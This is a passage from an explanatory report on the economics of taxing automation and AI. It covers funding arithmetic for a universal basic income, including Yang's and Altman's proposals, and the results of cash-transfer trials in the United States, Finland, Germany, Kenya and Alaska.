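The paper's claim that the tax helps both owners and workers depends on returning the revenue to the firms. Suppose workers receive it instead and spend half of it on the industry's products. With automation at 35 per cent, owners' profits would then exceed their level before automation by 0.9 per cent of the wage bill, compared with 1.6 per cent without the tax. Owners therefore have a reason to oppose an automation tax that funds a basic income, even if the model is right.

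### Why a profits tax and a basic income don't change the 65 per cent

A 25 per cent tax on profits leaves a firm with 75 per cent of the gain from each automated task. The gain from the next task becomes 0.75 × (0.7 − 0.05 − α), which still reaches zero when α is 65 per cent. The tax reduces the savings and the costs by the same share, so it never makes a worthwhile task unprofitable, which is an advantage for a government that only wants to raise money.

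In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, general revenue funds a basic income that gives the same amount to people with and without jobs. This raises each firm's sales by a fixed amount whether or not the firm automates another task, so it doesn't change the firm's decision about automating. The paper therefore calls a basic income a complement to the automation tax, since the payment protects living standards while the tax changes what firms do.

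A basic income could even increase automation slightly. Higher profits attract new firms, and each firm bears a smaller share of the lost spending when there are more of them. With 14 firms instead of seven, each would automate 67.5 per cent of its tasks.

Giving workers a share of profits slightly reduces automation, because the money they have to spend then depends on how well all the firms are doing. If workers received half of all profits, firms would still automate about 64 per cent of tasks. A public wealth fund that owned half of every company and paid out its returns would probably slow automation little more than this.

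### What happens when the assumptions change

The example keeps wages fixed, but displaced workers looking for jobs would push them down. If the wage fell to 0.8, the saving from each task would shrink to 0.5 and firms would automate 46 per cent of tasks, against a joint optimum of 22 per cent at that wage. The gap between the two would narrow from 30 percentage points to 24. It would disappear only if wages fell so low that machines were no longer worth buying, which would be bad for workers.

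The example also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, firms would automate 61 per cent, still far above 35 per cent. The model also leaves out spending by the engineers, builders and AI companies' staff who receive some of the money firms pay for machines and their installation. At 65 per cent automation, those payments come to about 41 per cent of the original wage bill.

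New jobs matter more. If displaced workers recovered their whole wage (η = 1), no spending would disappear, and firms would be right to automate 70 per cent of tasks. If they moved to jobs paying 20 per cent more, each firm would ignore most of the extra sales its automation created for other firms, and so would automate too little. The right policy would then be a subsidy of about 0.09 per task. Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. But sales depend on total spending, so a new job helps even if someone other than a displaced worker gets it.

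The size of the tax depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. That may be reasonable for the whole economy, but truck drivers buy very little freight. If they spent 2 per cent of their income on it, the right tax would be 0.012 per task instead of 0.30. The paper argues that looking at a single industry understates the harm, since a driver's lost spending also hurts shops, landlords and everyone else. That is true, but a tax set to cover those losses would also have to account for the new spending that automation creates elsewhere.

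More seriously, the model leaves out what buyers gain. The industry produces as much after automation as before, so weaker demand leads to lower prices rather than unsold goods. As automation rises from 35 to 65 per cent, the price of one task's output falls by 0.105 while its cost falls by only 0.06, and owners lose the difference. The paper counts that loss but not the benefit to buyers. The 35 per cent it treats as ideal for the firms is the level a cartel would choose to keep prices up. In this example, workers' lost income (21 per cent of the original wage bill) is still twice what buyers gain, so the omission weakens the case for the tax but does not defeat it.

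The model can be tested by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors, since that combination would be hard to explain without the trap. The paper accepts that displacement has not reached the scale needed for this test, and may never do so if new jobs appear quickly enough. Until displacement reaches that scale, a tax as high as 30 per cent of the wage would charge companies for harm that nobody has observed.

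### Santens's reply

Scott Santens, whose essay helped to popularise the trucking scenario, answered the paper in a guest article, Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He accepts that the trap is real, but objects that the model defines a basic income as a fixed sum that can't affect anyone's behaviour, so the finding that it has no such effect follows from the definition. He argues that people with a secure income can retrain, wait for a good job or start a business, and would then recover more of their lost wage. In the model, a higher recovery shrinks the trap. The paper itself warns that its result is not a judgement on every kind of basic income.

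Santens is right about the definition, but the improvement would have to be very large. A payment that goes to everyone doesn't by itself reduce the difference between having a job and losing one. To do that, it has to help people earn more after they lose a job, and it could also lead some of them to stay out of work longer. If it raised the share of their wage that displaced workers recover to 40 per cent, from 30, the gap between what firms automate and their joint optimum would narrow from 30 points to about 26.

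He also wants a dividend that rises as automation spreads, rather than a fixed sum. Such a dividend could slow automation slightly. Under the paper's formula for profit-sharing, if a 25 per cent profits tax funded payments to workers that rose and fell with profits, firms would automate 64.4 per cent of tasks instead of 65.

Santens's deeper disagreement is about the cause of the harm, which he blames on the rule that people need a job to have an income. Pollution is bad in itself, whereas replacing labour usually lets people produce more with less effort. He would let automation go as fast as it safely can and pay the dividend by taxing automation, land and financial transactions. Public companies would also issue about 1.5 per cent of new shares each year to a national fund.

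### Other reasons for a small, temporary tax

Other economists have found reasons to tax automation that don't depend on lost sales. They usually start from a rule that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under this rule, a government with enough other taxes should not tax the things companies use in production, because that makes goods more expensive to produce. Those things include robots and software, so a tax on them needs a special reason.

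*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) gives one reason to slow automation. A government can see what people earn but not how hard they had to work for it. If it gives generous help to everyone earning a clerk's income, an engineer may be able to earn that much in a few hours a week and receive the same help. A robot tax raises clerks' pay relative to engineers', which makes that choice less attractive and lets the government help clerks more.

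The 2020 version of their study puts the best tax at 5.1 per cent of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the second decade and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone who chose an occupation before 2018 has retired. If robots become cheaper as fast as computers did, the rate starts at 5.7 per cent but drops to 0.2 per cent after ten years.

That result depends on young people being able to choose work that machines make more valuable. This assumption looks weaker now that the clearest job losses are among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, including software development. The schedule is also hard to keep, because a government could help the remaining routine workers at any later date by raising the tax again. People may therefore not believe a promise to end it.

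In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government has no shortfall to make up. They therefore reject Bill Gates's argument that governments should tax robots to replace the revenue from lost jobs.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also want to influence wages that the income tax can't target separately. They work from estimates of how robots have changed pay at different income levels, rather than modelling how robots do each job. Their published result is a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. An earlier draft put it at 3.78 to 6.42 per cent. The rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot affects inequality less. The wage evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, so it provides little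 evidence about AI agents in offices.

The economist Uwe Thuemmel is more sceptical. Thuemmel (2018) found that a robot tax in the United States would bring only small benefits, and that the best rate and the benefits would both become negligible as robots got cheaper. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel 2023) found instead that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax is best once they are cheap. The change shows how sensitive these models are. In the later paper, adjusting the income tax brings most of the benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

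Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) gives a reason for slowing automation that fits displaced drivers and clerks better. People who lose their work often recover part of their income later, but they can't borrow against that future income while they retrain or look for a job. Companies decide how fast to automate without considering that the losses come when workers can least afford them. Slowing automation spreads those losses over a longer period.

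In this model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8 per cent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.2 per cent. A 2022 working paper put the gain at 4 per cent, but supporters of automation taxes should no longer use that figure.

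| Study | Reason for the tax | Best rate | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Companies ignore the sales they cost others | 30% of the wage, in the example | Until displaced workers recover their income |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older routine workers can't change occupation | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% of a robot's price | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax can't target the affected wages | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | No set end, but may fall as robots spread |
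| Thuemmel (2018) | Narrower wage gaps make redistribution easier | Above zero, with small benefits | Negligible once robots are cheap |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |

The percentages in the table are shares of different things. A tax of 30 per cent of a clerk's $45,000 wage is $13,500 a year. If an AI agent does the clerk's work for $5,000 of tokens, a 5 per cent tax on the agent is $250. In trucking, a 5 per cent tax would add about 4 cents to Aurora's planned price of 85 cents a mile, leaving it well below the $1 a mile a driver costs. A 30-cent tax would raise the price to $1.15 and keep many drivers at work. A tax of the size most of these economists recommend would delay automation where it saves companies little, but would not protect jobs where machines are much cheaper.

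### Letting automation run and sharing the proceeds

The best argument against slowing automation is that it would leave less to share. In the seven-firm example, holding automation at 35 per cent gives up cost savings worth 6 per cent of the original wage bill. According to Costinot and Werning, technological progress is "always welcome", even when the choice of taxes is limited. The government can tax the gains and use the revenue to compensate the people who lose.

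*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* makes a related argument about a future in which AI can do all essential work. Computers and robots would then be the scarcest part of production, and their owners would receive a growing share of all income. The paper concludes that the most lasting way to reduce inequality is to spread that income, either by giving everyone some of the capital or by taxing capital income to fund a basic income that rises with it. A tax that limited the number of machines would shrink the basic income's source of funding.

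But the people who lose need to receive the money in time. Beraja and Zorzi support a tax because they assume that governments can't fully protect displaced workers in other ways. They calculate that a wage supplement totalling about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation would help those workers as much as the tax does. Paying it to all 12 million or so drivers, warehouse workers and clerks would cost roughly $245 billion over several years. That is large compared with existing American programmes for displaced workers, but about a tenth of the gross annual cost of Stern's basic income.

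There is less reason to slow automation if a plan pays displaced workers enough than if the payment is small or might never pass. To fund a basic income from the gains of automation, it is better to tax profits and capital gains and let automation continue. If legislators also want to give workers more time, they could add a separate charge of a few per cent on new machines and AI services, with an end date in the law, and leave its revenue out of the budget for the basic income.

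## Calculating how large a payment the taxes can fund

The size of the payment depends on four numbers:

yearly payment per adult = tax rate × share of saved wages that becomes taxable profit × wages replaced ÷ number of adults

Suppose, for illustration, that machines replace $300 billion of wages a year, half of that becomes taxable profit, and the government taxes the profit at 30 per cent. The tax would raise $45 billion a year. The United States had 269.8 million adults in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026), so each would receive about $167 a year, or $14 a month.

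The other half of the saving pays for the machines or reaches customers as lower prices. In an industry as competitive as trucking, much less than half might end up as profit.

### The sum for drivers, warehouse workers and clerks

If machines replaced every driver, warehouse worker and clerk, employers would save about $570 billion a year in wages. At the same rates, the tax would raise $86 billion a year, or $317 for each adult.

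The wage bill is approximate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates annual pay as if everyone worked full time, which overstates what part-time workers earn. But the wage bill also leaves out what employers would save on pensions, insurance and payroll taxes. Nationally these add 21 per cent to wages, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026). Including them would raise the payment to about $385 a year.

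A more plausible case for the next decade gives a much smaller payment. In this case, carriers automate the 200,000 long-distance truckload jobs that Viscelli thought most vulnerable, Amazon avoids 600,000 hires, as its internal plans propose, and the number of clerks falls by the roughly 455,000 that official projections imply. At current pay, employers save about $58 billion a year. The tax raises less than $9 billion of that, which gives each adult $32 a year.

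### The taxes that disappear with the wages

Taxes on wages already pay for much of what the government does. If the replaced wages of $300 billion were taxed at 25 per cent and the workers find no other job, the treasury loses $75 billion a year. It collects $45 billion from the new tax, so it is $30 billion worse off before paying any basic income.

The 25 per cent rate matches Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of the average American tax on labour. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across OECD countries, so the loss could be larger outside the United States.

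The loss shrinks if displaced workers find new jobs and pay tax on their new wages:

net revenue = revenue from the new tax − tax rate on wages × wages replaced × (1 − share of old pay recovered)

| Share of old pay earned in new jobs | Wage taxes lost | Left from the $45 billion | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 billion | −$30 billion | −$111 |
| 30% | $52.5 billion | −$7.5 billion | −$28 |
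| 40% | $45 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 82%, as for a long-haul driver who moves to local deliveries | $13.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $117 |

The tax therefore leaves the most money for a basic income when displaced workers have found good jobs and need the payment least. In the automation scenario, where they don't find good jobs, the government needs most of the new revenue to replace the revenue it has lost.

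A higher tax rate would help, but with no new jobs, a 50 per cent tax on the extra profits would exactly replace the lost revenue and leave nothing for a basic income. The table leaves out some smaller revenue gains. Engineers at AI companies pay income tax, and shoppers who save money on one thing spend it on another, which supports other taxed jobs.

### What $1,000 a month would require

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.24 trillion a year gross. If half the savings were taxed at 30 per cent, machines would have to replace $21.6 trillion of wages a year to cover it. American wages and salaries totalled $13.6 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Compensation of Employees*, a FRED series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

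Even if machines did every paid job in the country, the tax would raise only $2 trillion, enough for $628 a month. The government would lose $3.4 trillion in taxes on wages. To replace that revenue and pay $1,000 a month, it would need to tax the extra profits at about 98 per cent.

This calculation assumes that machines only take over existing work and the economy produces no more than before. A plan to fund $1,000 a month therefore needs either much faster growth or taxes on income and spending unrelated to automation.

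The January figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, all at yearly rates, give an idea of how large those other taxes would have to be:

- Americans paid $3.22 trillion in personal taxes, mostly on income, to all levels of government. Funding the payment this way would mean roughly doubling them.
- They received $2.31 trillion in dividends. Taking every dollar would not cover the cost.
- They spent $21.5 trillion as consumers. A value-added tax on all of it would need a rate of 15 per cent, and a more realistic one that covered half would need 30 per cent.

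Ending existing benefits would bring in less than it seems. Social Security costs $1.62 trillion, half as much as the basic income, but a typical retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from it and would lose money if the basic income replaced it. Unemployment insurance costs only $37 billion. *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, points out that moving money from unemployment benefits to a payment for everyone takes it from people without jobs and gives much of it to people who have them.

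### What low, middle and high earners would gain or pay

The net cost is less than $3.24 trillion, and how much less depends on who pays the tax. Americans' income from work, property and business averages about $80,000 per adult. A 15 per cent tax on all of it, with no deductions, would cover the $12,000 payment. The table applies that tax to three people whose average income is $80,000, and compares it with a tax that only the richest pays.

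| Income | Payment | Tax at 15% | Net result | Net result if only the highest earner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 | +$12,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 | +$12,000 |
| $160,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 | −$24,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000 in both cases, but the net cost is $12,000 with the broad tax and $24,000 if only the highest earner pays. Taxing only the people who gain from automation would bring the net cost closer to $24,000.

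*What you really mean when you claim to support UBI* gives a similar example for California, in which taxes on individuals rise by 30 per cent. A person earning $46,000 would pay about as much in tax as they received in basic income. People earning up to about $125,000 would still be better off than they are today.

But a 30 per cent increase would not pay for the plan. Personal taxes and social insurance contributions raise about $5.3 trillion a year, so the increase would bring in roughly $1.6 trillion, half the cost of paying adults alone. To cover that full cost, those taxes would have to rise by about 61 per cent, and many people who gain in the California example would then lose.

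### Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend

Yang's 2020 presidential campaign promised every adult citizen $1,000 a month, at a gross cost of about $2.8 trillion a year. Yang expected to fund this through a value-added tax, savings on existing programmes, economic growth, and other taxes. The table compares the amounts on the campaign's website with what a cautious budget office could count.

| Source of money | Yang's estimate | Amount to count |
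|---|---|---|
| Value-added tax of 10% | $800 billion | Up to $800 billion |
| Benefits that people give up for the dividend | $500–600 billion | Up to $600 billion |
| Less spending on health care, prisons and homelessness | $100–200 billion | Nothing until someone measures it |
| Tax revenue from faster growth | $800–900 billion | Nothing |
| Taxes on high earners, financial trades and carbon | No total given | Unknown |
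| **Total** | **$2.2–2.5 trillion** | **Up to $1.4 trillion** |

The estimate for the value-added tax is reasonable. It assumes that the tax covers a little over half of consumer spending, as it might if rent and most health care were exempt. At January 2026 spending levels, a 10 per cent tax on half of consumer spending would raise about $1.1 trillion. But the tax would also raise consumer prices by around 5 per cent, so the $12,000 payment would buy only what $11,400 buys today.

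The savings on benefits depend on what people choose, because Yang would have let them keep their existing benefits or take the dividend. Someone with $2,000 a year in food stamps would switch, saving the government $2,000. Someone with $15,000 in benefits would keep them, saving the government the $12,000 dividend. To save $600 billion, the plan would need nearly everyone on such programmes to face this choice. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts benefits other than Social Security, veterans' benefits, Medicare and Medicaid at $724 billion, including health insurance subsidies, which most people could not replace with cash.

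Stanford HAI reports that Yang also expected savings from higher employment and from fewer people in prison, in emergency rooms and on the street. These savings are possible, but the government can't spend them until they occur.

The growth estimate is the plan's most serious mistake. It comes from a 2017 study by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, which found that paying every adult $1,000 a month would make the economy about $2.5 trillion larger after eight years. That result depends on the government borrowing all the money. When taxes on households funded the payments, the study's basic model showed no extra growth. Yang therefore counted both the revenue from taxes and the growth estimated for a plan without them.

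Even with the growth, raising $800–900 billion would take about a third of the extra output, while federal taxes normally collect about a sixth. Without that revenue, the remaining taxes would have to raise at least $1.4 trillion. Taxes on carbon, financial trades and high earners' wages typically each raise from tens of billions to the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Sam Altman's fund of shares and land

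Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund to spread the gains from AI. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would give it cash worth 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would divide both among all adult citizens. Altman expected each of 250 million adults to receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

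| | Value in 2021 | Value after ten years | After a 15% fall caused by the tax | Yearly tax at 2.5% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $8,500 in shares |
| Land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $5,100 in cash |

The arithmetic is correct, but half of the payment depends on company and land values both doubling. At 2021 values, with the same 15 per cent fall, the payment would be $6,800. Altman's total also double-counts some land, because a company's market value already includes the land it owns.

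A permanent tax would probably reduce the values by more than 15 per cent. Suppose investors want a 5 per cent return, so they will pay $100 for land that brings in $5 a year. With the tax, they need 7.5 per cent of the price each year, 5 per cent for themselves and 2.5 per cent for the fund, so they will pay only $67, a third less. If company shares also fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700 instead of $13,500.

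Most of the payment would also be in shares rather than cash. A recipient who kept $8,500 of shares would receive about $110 in dividends in the first year, at a yield of 1.3 per cent. Anyone who needed the money for rent would have to sell the shares. If everyone sold, buyers would need $2.1 trillion a year, twice the annualized amount American households saved in January 2026. Foreign investors and companies could buy some of the shares, but the price would probably fall.

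Altman's fund is still better suited than Yang's value-added tax to taxing the gains from AI, because the payment grows if AI succeeds. It does little for people who lose their jobs before then, apart from the cash funded by the land tax. A homeowner with land worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 a year in land tax, about as much as one adult would receive in cash.

### How much growth would be enough

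Suppose the government collects 30 per cent of any extra output and spends all of it on the basic income. Paying $1,000 a month would then require an extra $10.8 trillion of output a year, about a third of the economy's present size of roughly $32 trillion. If AI added 1 percentage point a year to growth, the extra output would reach that level in about 30 years. At 3 points it would take about ten years, and at 10 points about three.

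But other public spending would compete for that money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services, and at first each automated task costs 20 per cent less. The economy grows by 12 per cent, yet budget deficits widen by nearly 1 per cent of output.

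The deficit widens because income moves from wages to capital. If a government taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and 5 per cent of national income moves from wages to capital, it loses revenue worth 1 per cent of national income. Total revenue still rises as the economy grows, but more slowly than output. Meanwhile, people with higher incomes want better schools and hospitals, and rising wages make those more expensive to run.

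If governments keep public services at their present level, deficits instead fall by 1.5 per cent of output. In the United States, a saving of that size would be about $480 billion a year, or $1,800 for each adult, but hospitals and schools would get nothing from the growth. If foreigners own the extra machines, Bastani and colleagues find that public finances get worse even if services are frozen, because much of the income leaves the country untaxed.

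In the model, workers whose tasks machines take over always find other work and wages rise, which is better for the public finances than the automation scenario. A model with lasting unemployment would show a larger loss of revenue and more spending on benefits.

### Payments when AI does most of the work

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates how productive AI must be to fund a transfer worth 11 per cent of national output, slightly more than it would cost today to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The required productivity depends heavily on the share of AI profits that reaches the public. If that share rises from about 15 to 33 per cent, AI needs to be only about 3.2 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it can do. Further increases in the share reduce the required productivity by less and less, even if the state takes full ownership of the AI companies.

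The size of the profits matters as much as the public's share of them. The AI owners' rent in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, an eighth of national output or a quarter with more pricing power, approaches half in an extreme case. A payment worth 11 per cent of output would need the following tax rates:

| AI owners' rent as a share of output | Tax rate needed on that rent |
|---|---|
| One eighth | 88% |
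| One quarter | 44% |
| One half | 22% |

It is therefore hard to fund a basic income from AI profits alone unless those profits become enormous. The table also assumes that owners can't move the rent abroad and that the government doesn't need the money to replace lost taxes on wages.

If a government promises the payment without enough revenue, debt can grow out of control. In the same model, a state that funds a universal income from too narrow a tax base ends up with an interest rate on its debt that is higher than its economic growth rate. Suppose it starts with debt equal to a year's output, pays 5 per cent interest while the economy grows by 3 per cent, and borrows another 3 per cent of output each year for the basic income. After ten years, its debt is about 154 per cent of output and rising faster each year. States in the model that tax enough avoid this, and some put their surpluses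 into a public wealth fund.

Legislators would also have to decide how the payment grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If output doubled in ten years, a $12,000 payment would fall from about 10 per cent of output to 5 per cent. The payment would be easy to afford, but recipients would fall far behind the owners of capital. The paper recommends tying the payment to income from capital instead, and predicts that owners would lobby for slower increases.

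It also predicts that as income shifts to the owners of computers and robots, the share going to AI software will shrink towards zero. A token tax could help at first, but its revenue would eventually become too small to matter. A tax on capital income, including income from computers and robots, would keep its value. That forecast depends on software becoming abundant and cheap, whereas *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that the owners of AI models keep their pricing power. A drafter who can't tell which assumption is right should tax profits wherever they arise in the AI industry, rather than tax one product.

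### What happens to prices

Supporters often expect AI to make goods so cheap that even a small payment would buy a comfortable life. Lower prices could be worth more than the payment. In the opening example, if all of the $150 billion that didn't become profit reached shoppers as lower prices, each adult would gain $556 a year, compared with $167 from the tax. The actual gain from lower prices would be smaller, because some of that money pays for machines.

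Some prices could rise, however. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models what happens when people spend the money they save on automated goods. Suppose a household spends $10,000 a year on such goods and $12,000 on rent, and the price of the goods halves. If it buys the same amount of goods, it has $5,000 left over. If every household in a city does the same and nobody can build more homes, they may bid rents up from $12,000 to $17,000. If they buy twice as many goods instead, they have nothing extra to spend on housing, and rents stay the same.

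In that model, owners of homes and land may gain the most, even if they have nothing to do with AI. The results come from simulations rather than data, so they don't predict how far rents would rise. Still, they give a reason to include land in the taxes that fund a basic income, as Altman proposed, and to allow more building where homes are scarce.

Whether prices rise overall depends mainly on whether the government funds the payment through taxes or borrowing. A payment of $3.24 trillion equals 15 per cent of all consumer spending. If the government borrowed the money and people spent most of it, demand would far exceed what the economy can now produce. If taxes funded the payment, demand would rise much less.

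Ordinary inflation also reduces the value of a fixed payment. Consumer prices rose 2.8 per cent in the year to January 2026. At that rate, $12,000 would buy about a quarter less after ten years. The law should at least raise the payment in line with prices, and the budget should include the cost of those increases.

### Errors to look for in a funding plan

- Counting the same revenue twice. Budget forecasts already include the 21 per cent tax on the profits that forecasters expect from AI. If a plan raises the rate on those profits to 30 per cent, only the extra nine points are new money. In the opening example, that would cut the payment from $167 to $50.
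- Treating wealth as yearly income. A public fund with $2 trillion of shares could sell everything and give each adult $7,400, but only once. If it kept the shares and paid out 3 per cent a year, each adult would get $222.
- Counting the wrong people. The $3.7 trillion that Bourne gave Semafor as the cost of paying every American is enough for 308 million people, which is more than the number of adults and fewer than the whole population. Paying all 342 million residents would cost $4.1 trillion.
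- Comparing one plan's gross cost with another's net cost. *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI* sets the gross cost of a basic income, $3.96 trillion, against the net cost of a negative income tax, about $650 billion.
- Using the wrong total for a percentage. The same essay says that $3.96 trillion would increase a federal budget of $6.1 trillion by about 40 per cent. The increase is 65 per cent. The payment would make up about 40 per cent of the new, larger budget.

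## Checking what unconditional payments do to work and income

The funding sums so far depend on people earning as much after the payment starts as before. If they work less, the taxes raise less and the rates have to go up. In the best recent American trial, recipients worked somewhat less. Trials in Finland and Germany found little or no change in employment. In Kenya and Alaska, people changed the kind of work they did more than whether they worked.

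Most of this evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose recipients by lottery and compare them with similar people who get little or nothing. Almost everyone in Alaska receives the state's dividend, so economists instead compare Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began.

| Place and period | Who receives the money | Payment | Comparison group |
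|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low or modest incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years, in place of unemployment benefit | Other people on the same benefits |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people |
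| Rural Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in the chosen villages | About $22.50 a month, promised for 12 years | Villages without payments |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Almost every resident, including children | A yearly dividend, between $331 and $2,072 up to 2015 | A mix of other states |

### What the recipients did

Sam Altman helped to pay for the Texas and Illinois trial through the research group OpenResearch. Households in the trial had an average income of $29,900, which the payments raised by about 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. These figures come from the paper's September 2025 revision. In the first version, the fall in participation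 was 2 points, so summaries written in 2024 understate it.

Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group. Their household's other income fell by about $3,300 a year, or about 29 cents for each extra dollar they got. The household therefore ended up about $8,100 a year better off.

Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, although supporters often hope that a secure income will let people hold out for a better job. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the 7.8 months usual in the comparison group. Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and most of the time they gained on leisure. They felt better in the first year, but by the second year their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's, even while the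 payments continued.

Finland's monthly payment of €560 was roughly what an unemployed person already received after tax, so people who stayed out of work gained almost nothing. But recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the payment if they found one. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that taxes and lost benefits would take 42.5 per cent of a €2,000 monthly wage from recipients and 65.5 per cent from the comparison group, who were on ordinary benefits. Taking such a job would therefore leave a recipient €1,150 a month better off, compared with €690 for someone in the comparison group.

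That large incentive had little effect. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year, the gap was 6.6 days, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits in January 2018, which affected the two groups differently. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, a later evaluation using official records, also found no substantial effect on employment.

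The health results were better. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency that ran the trial, surveyed participants by phone. Its *Basic income experiment* (2020) reports that recipients felt less depressed and lonely and were more satisfied with their lives. But only 20 per cent of people answered the survey, according to Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025), and those who did may not be typical. *Health effects of cash transfers* used prescription records, which avoid that problem, and found that recipients' use of psychiatric drugs fell by 8 to 11 per cent. The improvement in mental health largely faded after the payments stopped.

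In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found that recipients in the German trial had almost the same employment rate as the comparison group, and could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points either way. Recipients' working time was 1.3 hours a week lower relative to the comparison group. That is in the same range as the American result, but with only 107 recipients it could also be chance. The German trial is often summed up as showing no effect on work, which makes the two trials seem to disagree more than they do. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that the German recipients saved around a third of the money and that their mental health improved.

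Bernhard and colleagues also estimated that the shorter hours reduced government revenue from taxes and social insurance by about €94 a month for each recipient, nearly 8 per cent of the payment, though this estimate is also uncertain. A rough American figure is similar. If household earnings fall by 29 cents for each dollar paid out and are taxed at 25 per cent, the government loses about 7 cents. On a basic income with a gross cost of $3.24 trillion, that would be about $235 billion a year. The true figure could be quite different, because most adults have higher incomes than the people in the trial and may react differently to $1,000.

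In Kenya the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages. The latest published results, in *Universal Basic Income* by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), come from a survey of households and businesses after about two years. The total hours people worked did not change, but many villagers left paid farm work to work for themselves, mostly in small shops. The number of non-farm businesses grew by a quarter and their net revenue nearly doubled. Households consumed 5 per cent more, almost all of it food, and people were less depressed.

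Other villages were promised the same monthly amount for only two years. By the time of the survey they had received as much money as the villages with the 12-year promise. Their businesses had grown less, but the gap was not quite statistically significant. Villages that got the two years' money at once did about as well as those with the 12-year promise. Shopkeepers need a fair sum to buy their first stock, which is easier to raise from a lump sum, or from many years of expected payments, than from $22.50 a month that will soon end. An American clerk has less to gain from being able to raise such a sum.

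Alaska's dividend has had no clear effect on the number of people in work. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) estimate that employment was 0.1 percentage points higher than it would have been without the dividend. The share of Alaskans in part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher, a rise of 17 per cent. The data can't show whether full-time workers cut their hours, people who had not been working took part-time jobs, or both.

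### Why the results differ

The size of the payment explains part of the difference. An average Alaskan family receives about $3,900 a year, too little to live on, so few people could quit a job because of it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the German payment raised participants' incomes by 46 to 110 per cent and hardly anyone stopped working.

The results also depend on who took part. The German participants came from a pool of 2 million applicants. They lived alone, so they had no partner's wage to fall back on, and the organisers excluded anyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. In Texas and Illinois, only 58 per cent of participants had a job at the start, and a third lived with a partner. The Finns had no choice about taking part, but many had been unemployed for a long time and a third had only a basic education, and a bigger reward for working does little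 for people whom employers won't hire.

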